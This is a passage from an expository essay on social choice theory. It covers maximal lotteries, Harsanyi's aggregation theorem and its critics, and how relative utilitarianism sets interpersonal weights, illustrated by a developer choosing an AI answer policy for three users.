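They also show that the winner can depend on the form of the ballot. If people may vote for every option they approve of, nearly the same axioms single out approval voting, which elects the option with the most approvals. Anonymity has to be slightly stronger, so that a vote for one option counts the same whatever else the voter approves of. If each of the 100 people approves of their top two options, B wins with 79 approvals, against 72 for A and 49 for C. May's conditions therefore lead to C on one kind of ballot and can lead to B on another, even though everyone's preferences are the same.

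### Maximal lotteries

A defender of the Borda rule has a good reply to anyone who says A must win. The defender can set aside 15 of the 100 voters, five with each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. These 15 form a perfect cycle, so a rule that satisfies anonymity and neutrality must leave all three options tied. Among the other 85, B beats A by 44 to 41 and C by 46 to 39. B is therefore the Condorcet winner among the 85 and tied for first among the 15, yet A is the Condorcet winner among all 100.

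*Population-consistency* requires that if two separate groups would each choose some outcome, the combined group must choose it too, perhaps along with others. The Borda rule satisfies this condition. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner satisfies it, at least if the rule has to choose options rather than rank them.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, combine population-consistency with *composition-consistency*. This second axiom requires that adding variants of an option leave every other option's probability unchanged, and that the variants split the original's probability in the proportions they would get if they were the only options. No reasonably decisive rule satisfies both axioms without lotteries, but exactly one does when lotteries are allowed.

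That rule returns the *maximal lotteries*, the random choices among options that no other random choice beats by expected majority margin. For the cycle among Ann, Ben and Cal, the maximal lottery gives each policy a probability of 1/3. For the nine voters above, it gives B a probability of 5/9, A 3/9 and C 1/9. Its expected margin against C, for example, is zero, because B leads C by three votes and A trails C by five, and 5/9 × 3 − 3/9 × 5 = 0. Von Neumann's 1928 theorem on two-player games guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and the lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it probability 1, so the 100 voters get A.

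Splitting the voters into groups of 15 and 85 causes no trouble here. The 15 now choose an even lottery over A, B and C instead of a three-way tie that includes B, while the 85 choose B for certain. Because the two groups choose different outcomes, population-consistency doesn't constrain what the combined group chooses.

To prove that no other rule qualifies, Brandl and colleagues first show that the axioms imply majority rule for two options. This excludes *random dictatorship*, which draws one voter by lot and adopts that person's favourite. They then suppose that a rule satisfies the axioms but for some profile returns a lottery that isn't maximal. They use population-consistency to extend this failure to profiles close to perfect balance, where every ranking has almost equally many supporters. They also show that a Condorcet winner must win near perfect balance. The rule would then have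 to return two different results throughout a region of profiles, but the framework allows multiple results only in exceptional cases.

That proof describes a profile by the fraction of people who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves the theorem for finite numbers of voters. It also shows that the theorem needs an infinite supply of possible options, because with a finite supply of four or more, other rules satisfy the axioms as well.

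The obvious objection is that chance may decide the outcome. Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy, though ancient Athens chose officials by lot. They think lotteries suit small decisions that recur, such as where coworkers have lunch, because the luck evens out over time. Chance plays a role only when there is no Condorcet winner. In a simulation with 15 voters and a distribution of preferences that political scientists commonly use, a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options and 59 per cent with fifty.

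### Choosing among the axioms

Holliday and Pacuit mention that other sets of axioms single out other rules, and they leave "the normative question of which set of axioms is preferable" for later. Mathematics can't answer that question, but some facts about the particular decision being made are relevant to it.

The choice of rule depends partly on what information the ballots contain and who could manipulate the procedure. Brandl and colleagues suggest that population-consistency guards against a planner who divides up the electorate to suit a purpose, and composition-consistency against one who adds variants of an option. If the people who run the vote also write the options, the Borda rule is a risky choice. The frequency of cycles also matters. Brandl and colleagues cite a summary of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that cycles probably aren't widespread. If that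 holds for the decision being made, Minimax and maximal lotteries will usually agree, and the main dispute is whether a Condorcet winner should always win.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On The Robustness of Majority Rule*, offer a more general argument for majority rule. Cycles can't arise if people's rankings fit certain patterns. For example, suppose nobody ranks policy Y, the middle one, last. Then everyone who prefers X to Y ranks them X, Y, Z, and so also prefers X to Z. If those people are a majority, X is the Condorcet winner. The same reasoning applies to Z, and if neither X nor Z beats Y, there is no cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin consider five requirements: the Pareto condition, anonymity, neutrality, Arrow independence and that ties be rare. They prove that majority rule satisfies all five on a larger class of patterns than essentially any other rule. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020),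 in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, add a sixth, that neither individuals nor coalitions can gain by misreporting their preferences. They show that if any rule satisfies all six requirements on a pattern, majority rule is the only one that does.

This is a good argument for majority rule if we accept Arrow independence. Without that axiom, the Borda rule satisfies the other four on the 2008 list for every pattern of preferences, including those where majority rule produces cycles. Maskin helped make this argument for majority rule, but in his paper on the Borda rule he calls Arrow independence "unjustifiably stringent."

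## Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum of utilities

The Borda rule relies on gaps in people's rankings as evidence of how strongly they prefer one option to another. Expected-utility functions are better evidence, and Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is about groups that use them.

Let U₁ to Uₙ be the people's expected-utility functions over some set of lotteries, and let W be the group's expected-utility function over the same lotteries. If the group respects the Pareto condition, there are weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

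W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi took the group's preferences to be the moral preferences of some actual person. In the running example, that person could be the developer, who ranks the three policies on behalf of Ann, Ben and Cal. Suppose the weights add up to 1, and Ann and Ben together have weight *s*. Then X scores *s*, Y scores 0.6 and Z scores 1 − *s*. The developer must choose X if *s* is above 0.6, Z if it is below 0.4, and Y if it is in between. With equal weights, *s* is 2/3 and X wins, but the premises don't determine *s*.

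### Why the utilities add up

The proof can start from a version of the Pareto condition called *Pareto indifference*, under which the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) reports that Harsanyi used this version in 1955 and suggested a stronger one in a footnote.

Every lottery gives each person some utility. For example, policy Y gives Ann, Ben and Cal 0.6 each, and a coin flip between X and Z gives them 0.5 each. If two lotteries give every person the same utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. W therefore depends only on the list of people's utilities.

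Suppose a mixture gives lottery p with probability *t* and lottery q with probability 1 − *t*. Each person and the group have expected-utility functions, so the mixture's utility is *t*·Uᵢ(p) + (1 − *t*)·Uᵢ(q) for person i and *t*·W(p) + (1 − *t*)·W(q) for the group. Averaging two lists of individual utilities therefore averages the group's values for them. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this, because W has to change at a steady rate along any straight line from one list to another. An extra 0.1 of utility for Cal, for example, must raise W by the same amount whatever utilities Ann, Ben and Cal already have.

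Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that makes the addition easier to see. In a simplified form, each person may receive a gift or nothing. In one lottery, both get gifts if a coin lands heads and neither does if it lands tails. In another, heads means that only the first person gets a gift and tails means that only the second does. Each person has an even chance of a gift in both lotteries, so both people are indifferent, and so is the group. If the group assigns 0 to nobody getting a gift, then

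½·W(both) = ½·W(first only) + ½·W(second only),

and doubling each side shows that the value of two gifts is the sum of their separate values. Those separate values are the weights. If the first person finds a smaller gift exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the full one, then the group must agree when nobody else is affected, so the smaller gift is worth 0.6 times the first person's weight.

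The assumptions so far allow negative weights. A developer could value X and Z at 1 and Y at 0 without violating Pareto indifference, because no two different lotteries over X, Y and Z give all three people the same utilities. The formula fits these values if Ann and Ben have a total weight of −5, Cal has a weight of −5, and the constant is 6. For Y, this gives −3 − 3 + 6 = 0. This developer prefers a coin flip between X and Z to Y, even though all three people prefer Y.

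A stronger condition rules such developers out by requiring the group to find p at least as good as q whenever everyone in it does. When the number of options is finite, Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, then implies that W is a weighted sum with no negative weights. Otherwise there would be two lotteries p and q such that nobody prefers q but the group does, which violates the condition. *Strong Pareto* adds that the group must strictly prefer p if everyone finds p at least as good as q and at least one person strictly prefers it. Then we can choose weights that are all positive.

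D'Aspremont and Mongin point out in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption called *Independent Prospects*. It requires that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. The gifts satisfy this assumption because each person can receive one alone. Ann and Ben violate it because any change that matters to Ann matters just as much to Ben, so Harsanyi hadn't proved the theorem for Ann, Ben and Cal. Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the conclusion holds without the assumption. Other proofs followed, including Fishburn's in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*. The argument from mixing lotteries works for Ann and Ben as it stands, since W can be linear even if two people's utilities always move together.

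### When the weights are determined

Independent Prospects does matter for whether the group's preferences reveal its weights. Once we fix the zero and unit of everyone's utility, the assumption guarantees that only one set of weights fits, apart from multiplying them all by the same positive number, because a choice that affects only one person shows how much the group cares about that person.

Without the assumption, the developer's preferences don't determine every weight. Suppose the developer is indifferent between X and Y. Then Ann and Ben's total weight must be 1.5 times Cal's. If Cal has 2, Ann and Ben have 3 between them, but this could be 1.5 each, or 2.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben. It could even be 5 for Ann and −2 for Ben. A lottery's score is the same under all of these splits. Strong Pareto guarantees only that at least one set of positive weights fits the developer's preferences,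 so it doesn't show that the developer cares about Ben.

The difference would matter if Ben changed his mind, but the theorem doesn't connect what the group does before such a change with what it does afterwards. It concerns a single preference profile. If Ben came to share Cal's preferences, the developer could adopt entirely new weights and still satisfy every premise. May's and Arrow's theorems are different in this respect, because anonymity, neutrality and Arrow independence all constrain how results for one profile relate to results for another. A developer who wants a rule for future users, whose preferences nobody knows yet, needs some further principle for setting the weights. (Whether the weighted sum is utilitarian is a separate dispute.)

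### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that a group should have an expected-utility function. Suppose only one of two people can have a benefit, which is worth 1 unit of utility to whoever gets it. The group can give it to the first person or flip a coin for it. If both people's utilities have equal weight, the expected total is 1 either way. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake", as Mongin and Pivato (2018) recount in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*.

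Whatever the weights, a group that maximizes expected utility can't strictly prefer the coin flip. If it is indifferent about who gets the benefit, it assigns the same expected utility to both results and to every lottery between them. If it favours one person, it should give that person the benefit. Yet preferring the coin flip seems sensible in the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one present and two children and would rather draw lots than pick a child. Anyone who ranks lotteries by the Nash product of people's expected gains has to reject the same premise.

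One of Harsanyi's two replies was that a group's decisions should meet ordinary standards of rationality, just as an individual's should. Amartya Sen answered that this assumes the disputed claim that those standards include expected utility when deciding how to treat several people.

Harsanyi's more interesting reply was that the second person has already had a fair chance, because before birth either person might have turned out to be the one the group would favour. Once we count this "great lottery of life", he argued, the coin flip adds nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues objected in 2010 that lotteries over who one will be and lotteries over what will happen needn't obey the same axioms. Harsanyi's reply also seems to excuse too much, since a mother who always gave the present to her favourite could tell her other child that they might have been born the favourite.

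A better defence is to count unfair treatment as part of the result. Perhaps losing a fair draw is worth 0.1 to the loser, while being passed over is worth 0. The coin flip then has an expected total of 1.1, and the group can prefer it without violating expected utility. This works if the loser minds being passed over. If the group thinks a fair draw matters even when neither person cares about it, Diamond's objection stands, because Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent whenever everyone in it is.

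### Equal outcomes

Other egalitarians can accept expected utility for the group and reject the Pareto condition for risky choices. They care how evenly benefits are spread in the outcome, whereas Diamond cared about people's chances. The proof with gifts required the group to be indifferent between a lottery that is certain to treat two people alike and another that is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Anyone who values equal outcomes will object to that step.

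Mongin and Pivato give an example where the conflict is sharper. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people gets a utility of 81 and which gets 9. In another, it decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person expects 45 from the first lottery and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. If the group adds the square roots of their utilities, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less. However the coin lands, the total is 9 + 3 = 12 for the first lottery and 8 + 5 = 13 for the second, so the group prefers the second even though both people prefer the first.

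Harsanyi thought that anyone who felt the sum allowed too much inequality should give up the Pareto condition and keep expected utility. He considered this a large sacrifice, because it often means putting equality ahead of people's welfare. In this example the sacrifice is only half a unit of expected utility each, and it nearly triples what the worse-off person ends up with. But both people know the risk and want to take it, and it isn't obvious on whose behalf the group would be overruling them. The case for overruling people is stronger when they haven't agreed to a risk or don't understand it.

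### Different beliefs about facts

In all the lotteries so far, everyone accepts the same probabilities. That is reasonable for coins, but people disagree about what will happen if an AI system answers freely. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that someone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility with their own probabilities. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's premises generally contradict one another when people's probabilities differ. His result for two people assumes that both of them and the group satisfy Savage's axioms, that the group respects the Pareto condition, and that the two people rank at least one pair of prospects alike. It follows that the two people have either the same utilities or the same probabilities.

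To see why, suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, Cal thinks it is 0.4, and they have equal weights. When the group adds their expected utilities, it multiplies Ann's utility in the rain by 0.6 and Cal's by 0.4. If it doesn't rain, these numbers are reversed. The group therefore favors Ann's preferences if it rains and Cal's if it doesn't. But Savage's axioms require the group to rank outcomes the same way whether or not it rains. If Ann and Cal have different utilities, the group can do this only if they agree on the probability of rain or one of them has no weight.

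Mongin and Pivato illustrate the problem with an example that amounts to a bet. If it rains, Ann gains 20 and Cal loses 10, and if it stays dry, Cal gains 20 and Ann loses 10. Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, and Cal thinks it is 0.4. Each therefore expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so both want to bet, and the Pareto condition requires the group to approve. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, because Ann and Cal agree to the bet only because their disagreement about the weather offsets their disagreement about who should win.

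The bet looks worse if the loser loses 25. Each of them still expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2. But one will gain 20 and the other will lose 25, so their total will fall by 5 whether or not it rains. A group that gives them equal weight can see, without any forecast, that the bet will make things worse, yet the Pareto condition requires the group to approve it. This argument uses only *statewise dominance*, the principle that one should prefer an option that turns out better whatever happens, which is weaker than expected utility. Mongin and Pivato report that the contradiction generally remains when this principle replaces Savage's stronger one, so adopting a weaker theory of rational choice does little to avoid it.

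Agreement about an AI policy could be spurious in the same way. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate might both want a system to discuss abortion frankly because each expects it to win converts to their own side. At least one of them must be wrong, so a developer who counted their agreement as a reason for frankness would be relying on a mistake.

One response is to respect people's values but not their forecasts, since Ann's probability of rain can be wrong in a way that her utilities can't. The group could form its own view of the facts and apply the Pareto condition only to outcomes. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse found a difficulty with this. An outcome under one description is a gamble under a more detailed one. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice of dessert, to which we can add numbers. Ann values ice cream at 10 and pie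 at 0, and Cal the reverse. Ann is 90 per cent sure that any dessert will be ice cream, while Cal is 90 per cent sure it will be pie. If "dessert" counts as an outcome, each values it at 9, for a total of 18. If ice cream and pie count as separate outcomes, the total is 10 whichever they get. If their total without dessert is 14, the group would want dessert under the first description but not under the second.

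Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 2004 that applies the Pareto condition only to choices that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. This excludes the bet on rain but still covers bets on a fair coin. With the other premises unchanged, the group's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probability for any event is a weighted average of people's probabilities.

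Even this restricted condition can lead a group to choose badly when its members know different things. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, a key is in one of three drawers. Ann and Ben both start by assigning 49 per cent to each outer drawer and 2 per cent to the middle one. Ann then learns that the key isn't on the right, and Ben learns that it isn't on the left. Each now thinks there is about a 4 per cent chance that it is in the middle. Given a choice between a bet that pays 100 if the key is in either outer drawer and one that pays 100 if it is in the middle, both prefer the first. They agree about the probability of every payoff, so the restricted Pareto condition applies and the group must choose the first bet too. But if Ann and Ben had shared what they had learned, they would have known that the key was in the middle.

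The mistake comes from combining Ann's and Ben's conclusions without asking for their evidence. They want the same thing, so the problem isn't how to weigh one person against another. A developer who collects only people's preferred answers, or even their probabilities, can make the same mistake.

### Incomplete preferences

The theorem also requires each person to be able to compare any two lotteries. Suppose Ann still prefers X to Y and Y to Z but can only place Y somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9 on her scale. We can represent her by a set of utility functions, one for each value in that range, and say that she finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

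Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended Harsanyi's theorem in 2015 to people who each have a set of utility functions, according to Kurata and Nakamura's *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026). The group may also have a set of utility functions. If it respects the Pareto condition, each of its functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person.

This leaves the group a lot of freedom. With equal weights, X totals 2, while Y totals 1.7 if Ann's value for Y is 0.5 and 2.1 if it is 0.9. A developer who keeps the whole range can't rank X and Y, although Ann, Ben and Cal each can. The Pareto condition also lets the developer settle the choice by ignoring part of Ann's uncertainty, either keeping only 0.5 and choosing X or keeping only 0.9 and choosing Y.

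To prevent this, Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if nobody finds p at least as good as q, the group must not either. They prove that, for every combination of people's utility functions, the group must then have a function that is a weighted sum of that combination. A developer committed to equal weights would have to keep Ann's whole range and accept that X and Y are sometimes incomparable. The proof assumes there are two outcomes that everyone's functions rank the same way. X, Y and Z don't include such a pair, because Cal's ranking is the reverse of Ann's, but adding a policy everyone likes least, such as insulting the user, would provide one.

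### Small violations of the Pareto condition

No real developer will respect every unanimous preference exactly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that the weighted sum still holds approximately when violations are small. The group's utility is within ε/2 of some weighted sum with no negative weights if and only if, whenever everyone finds p at least as good as q, the group's utility for p is at most ε below its utility for q. The result assumes that the group has an expected-utility function, so it doesn't answer Diamond's objection.

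For example, suppose the developer values X at 1, Y at 0.45 and Z at 0, and a lottery gives X with probability 0.6 and Z otherwise. Ann and Ben are indifferent between Y and the lottery, and Cal prefers Y, but the developer values the lottery at 0.6 and so prefers it to Y by 0.15. No other violation is larger, so some weighted sum must come within 0.075 of the developer's values. One such sum gives Ann and Ben a total weight of 1 and Cal a weight of 0, then subtracts 0.075. It assigns 0.925 to X, 0.525 to Y and −0.075 to Z, each of which differs from the developer's value by 0.075.

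A developer this close to a weighted sum can still depart from it, but only when choosing between options whose scores differ by no more than ε. Nascimento also shows that the clash over beliefs is milder when people's values are similar. If their utilities for outcomes are nearly the same, a group can average their probabilities, use one person's utilities, and stay close to a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities.

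The approximate theorem offers little protection to a person whom the group ignores. Strong Pareto requires the developer to give Cal positive weight if some change could help Cal without affecting anyone else. The approximate version of Strong Pareto allows the developer to give Cal zero weight for every positive ε, because a developer who ignores Cal is always within ε/2 of a weighted sum in which Cal's weight is positive but tiny.

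## What the added utilities measure and how the weights are set

Harsanyi's theorem does not set the weights, so the developer's choice of policy depends on how much Cal counts compared with Ann and Ben. If Ann and Ben each have weight 1 and Cal has weight *k*, the weighted sum of utilities is highest for policy X (answer freely) when *k* is below 4/3, for Y (answer within limits) when *k* is between 4/3 and 3, and for Z (decline to answer) when *k* is above 3.

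The two thresholds are exchange rates between Cal's utility and Ann and Ben's. Moving from X to Y raises Cal's utility by 0.6 and lowers Ann and Ben's combined utility by 0.8, so it is worthwhile only if a unit of Cal's utility counts for more than 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 units of theirs. Moving from Y to Z raises Cal's utility by another 0.4 and lowers theirs by another 1.2, so the threshold is 1.2/0.4 = 3. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on compromises among agents with different goals, describes the general pattern. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of results from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and maximizing a weighted sum selects the point where the frontier's slope matches the weights.

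To choose *k* sensibly, the developer needs some idea of what a unit of Ann's utility is a unit of.

### Expected utility and well-being

Harsanyi thought he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the most total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that his theorem adds up numbers that represent people's preferences over gambles, not their well-being. Ann's utility of 0.6 for policy Y reflects which gambles she would take, but the theorem does not imply that Y takes her 60 per cent of the way from her lowest well-being to her highest.

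Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal are all keen gamblers. Y takes each of them 80 per cent of the way up their well-being scale, but they would swap it for a 60 per cent chance of their favourite policy. If everyone's scale is the same length, X has the most total expected utility (2 against 1.8 for Y), but Y has the most total well-being (2.4 against 2 for X). Sen concluded that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity. Weymark added that even the linearity depends on which numbers we use to represent people's preferences. If we used well-being instead, we would get the same group ranking by adding up a curved function of each person's well-being.

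Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), replies that before the 1940s the word "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning that Harsanyi could have failed to capture. She compares it to the size of cubic boxes. Anyone can see which of two boxes is bigger, but whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Early utilitarians could likewise tell which of two lives went better, but their use of the word didn't settle whether one improvement was twice as large as another. Harsanyi supplied a way to settle this using gambles, then proved a theorem about well-being measured that way.

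On this view, the story about the gamblers makes sense only if there is another way to measure well-being, and there are few candidates. Greaves considers counting the distinct levels of happiness between two states, or measuring whatever turns out to produce happiness in the brain, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. Both methods assume that well-being is nothing but happiness, and neither is available today.

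Even after Greaves's reply, someone can still think that Ann's taste for gambling shouldn't affect how much other people give up for her. But they have to reject one of Harsanyi's premises, such as the Pareto condition for lotteries, instead of objecting that he adds up the wrong quantity.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi while granting his critics their independent measure of well-being. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being on that measure. They assume that each person's well-being and preferences rank riskless outcomes in the same order, and that the observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. If the range of outcomes is rich enough, well-being and expected utility are then the same apart from their zeros and units.

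The observer adds well-being, so a gain of 0.1 for Ann always makes up for a loss of 0.1 for Cal, whatever level each starts from. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer also adds weighted expected utilities, so the same exchanges must balance on that scale too. If Ann's utility rose quickly over one part of her well-being scale and slowly over another, an exchange that balanced in the first part would not balance in the second. Her utility must therefore rise at a constant rate with her well-being.

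(The three gamblers aren't a counterexample, because three policies are too few. Adding their well-being ranks Y first, X second and Z third, and Harsanyi's formula gives the same ranking when *k* is 1.5. If Ann's and Cal's well-being could vary smoothly and separately, no value of *k* would fit.)

A critic who wants to distinguish well-being from expected utility must therefore deny that a utilitarian has to satisfy both expected utility and the Pareto condition under risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge serious objections to these conditions, including Diamond's.

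Neither defence helps the developer choose *k*. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum of well-being, and Fleurbaey and Mongin call the possibility of unequal weights a weakness from a utilitarian perspective.

### Equal weights and the scale from 0 to 1

Giving everyone the same weight means nothing until we fix the scales. If we wrote Cal's utilities as 0, 1.2 and 2, they would represent the same preferences as before, but equal weights would amount to *k* = 2 on the old scale.

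Anonymity doesn't determine the weights either, because a person's weight may depend on what they prefer. Börgers and Choo (2017) note in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi's theorem allows a planner to give little weight to people whose preferences show "bad taste", or extra weight to people with unusual preferences, to protect minorities. If Ann and Cal swapped preferences, they would swap weights too, and the result would be the same, as anonymity requires.

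*Relative utilitarianism* rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them up. The utilities for Ann, Ben and Cal are already on this scale, so *k* is 1 and X wins with 2, against 1.8 for Y and 1 for Z.

Several uniqueness theorems single out this rule. Börgers and Choo start with a question about the planner's choices. Suppose we move one percentage point of probability from Cal's worst policy to his best. How many points would we have to move from Ann's best to her worst to leave the planner indifferent, if nobody else were affected? The answer is *k*, so in principle a planner's choices reveal the weights. They then impose three axioms:

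- *Separability*: the rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. This excludes a bonus for being unusual.
- *Invariance*: the rate stays the same if people change their minds only about *redundant* options, meaning options that everyone finds exactly as good as one and the same lottery over the rest. When there are many options, this makes each person's weight constant, which excludes a penalty for bad taste.
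- *Anonymity*: everyone is treated symmetrically, so the constant weights are equal.

The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so a group of three needs more than 18 options. It also assumes Independent Prospects, so it doesn't cover groups such as Ann, Ben and Cal. Börgers and Choo offer the axioms as a description of how a planner might behave, and don't argue that planners ought to satisfy them.

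Dhillon and Mertens had already derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). Their axioms differ from Arrow's mainly in letting the group's preferences depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow's independence axiom forbids. They also need an intricate continuity axiom. Without it, as Börgers and Choo explain, someone's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences.

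Karni and Weymark need to add only one axiom to Harsanyi's premises. It requires impartiality between two people when their preferences are opposite and equally strong and everyone else is indifferent. The axiom can fix the weights only if we know when two preferences are equally strong. It leads to relative utilitarianism if we measure the strength of a preference as a share of the distance in utility between the person's worst and best options. Cal will dispute this measure if he thinks he has more at stake than Ann.

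### Scaling by the menu or by every possible option

"Worst" and "best" also need a list of options to refer to. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, distinguish the *menu*, which contains the options available now, from the set of all possible options, including those that nobody can choose at present. They begin with five conditions:

1. The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
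2. The group satisfies strong Pareto.
3. The rule satisfies anonymity.
4. The group's ranking of the menu doesn't depend on people's preferences about options outside it.
5. Removing options from the menu doesn't change how the group ranks the rest.

The last two conditions together imply Arrow independence, and no rule satisfies all five. Peitler and Schlag keep the first three and weaken either the fourth or the fifth.

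Peitler and Schlag argue against the fourth condition with an example from the economist David Pearce. Four children out of five prefer *x* to *y*, but only because *x* gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers *y* because only *y* would cure that child's fatal illness. Peitler and Schlag add options in which one of the other four children dies. Nobody is proposing those options, but comparing them with *x* and *y* shows how little the extra toy matters. Against the fifth condition, they cite Sen's example of someone who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had been another. The example shows that the other available options can change what a choice means.

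Their weaker conditions apply only to *comparable* options. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. The lottery can differ from person to person. For example, Y is comparable to X and Z, because Ann, Ben and Cal each find it as good as some lottery over those two. Y isn't redundant, because Cal's lottery differs from Ann's and Ben's. The weakened fifth condition lets us remove options from the menu without affecting the rest if the removed options are comparable to those that remain. The weakened fourth condition requires the group to ignore people's preferences about an option outside the menu if that option is comparable to the other possible options and remains comparable when those preferences change.

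Peitler and Schlag prove that weakening only the fifth condition leaves one rule, relative utilitarianism with each person's 0 and 1 set by the menu. Weakening only the fourth leaves only relative utilitarianism with 0 and 1 set by all possible options, which is Dhillon and Mertens's rule. Both theorems assume at least 2*n* + 4 possible options for *n* people, which is ten for a group of three. With fewer than 2*n* + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms. Unlike Dhillon and Mertens's theorem, these two cover groups in which some people have identical preferences, as Ann and Ben do.

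The proof for the menu version starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the group's utility a weighted sum for any given menu. Some menus have one option for each person, which that person likes best and everyone else likes least. On such a menu, exchanging two people's preferences has the same effect as exchanging the labels on their two options, so the group must be indifferent among all the options. We then add options like these to the menu of X, Y and Z, with utilities (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for Ann, Ben and Cal. They are comparable to the existing options, so the group's ranking of X, Y and Z stays the same, and the group remains indifferent among the new options. The group's utility for each new option is one person's weight, so the weights must be equal. The new options can then be removed without changing the ranking of X, Y and Z.

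The axioms rely mainly on the idea of a comparable option, which is one that lies within everyone's existing range. The weakened conditions stop only these options from affecting the group's ranking. This is already close to the view that the two ends of a person's range should set the scale. Peitler and Schlag defend drawing the line there because it stays as close as possible to Arrow's original conditions, but that isn't a reason to think that the two ends of Cal's range are as far apart as the two ends of Ann's.

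The choice between the two rules can determine whether someone dies. When a menu has only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the menu version is majority rule. In Pearce's example it chooses *x* by four to one, and the fifth child dies. The other version chooses *y* if the possible options include the deaths of the other four children, because the extra toy is then worth almost nothing on their scales.

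Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining, where options that nobody would accept seem irrelevant, and the other version for public policy, where governments often decide between two options at a time and should do so consistently. They conclude that no single rule suits every situation. But they warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice, so they advise using one of their two rules rather than an intermediate one.

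### The effect of an option that nobody would choose

Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, W, with utilities of −1 for Ann, −1 for Ben and 0.5 for Cal. All three prefer Y to W, so W has no chance. But Ann's utilities now run from −1 to 1, and so do Ben's. Rescaling them from 0 to 1 gives these figures:

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (answer freely) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
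| Y (answer within limits) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Z (decline) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Y now beats X, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Adding W halved the weight of each unit of Ann's and Ben's utility, which is the same as raising *k* from 1 to 2. Cal prefers Y to X, so he has a good reason to propose W.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) recounts that Arrow called a rule of this kind "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason in 1951. Scaling by all possible options prevents Cal from gaining by putting W on the menu, but only because W, if it counts as possible, has already made Y the winner. People can then argue over which options count as possible. Ann might insist on including a policy under which the system publishes Cal's home address, which is −9 on his scale. This makes his range ten times as long, and if W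 doesn't count as possible, *k* falls to 0.1. Cal's actual losses therefore count less when worse things could have happened to him.

Dhillon and Mertens assume that the list already includes everyone's best and worst conceivable options. This stops people from tampering with the list, but it also requires assuming that the distance from the worst conceivable life to the best is the same for everybody, which is a debatable interpersonal comparison.

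Another way to set the scale is to make everyone's utilities add up to 1, with the worst option at 0. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) reports that computer scientists who study social choice routinely assume something like this, and often defend it by citing earlier papers that did the same. *Variance normalization* instead rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same statistical spread. It uses every option, not just the two extremes, so one outlier affects the scale less. But somebody has to decide how much each option counts towards the spread, and if they all count equally, proposing the same option twice changes the weights.

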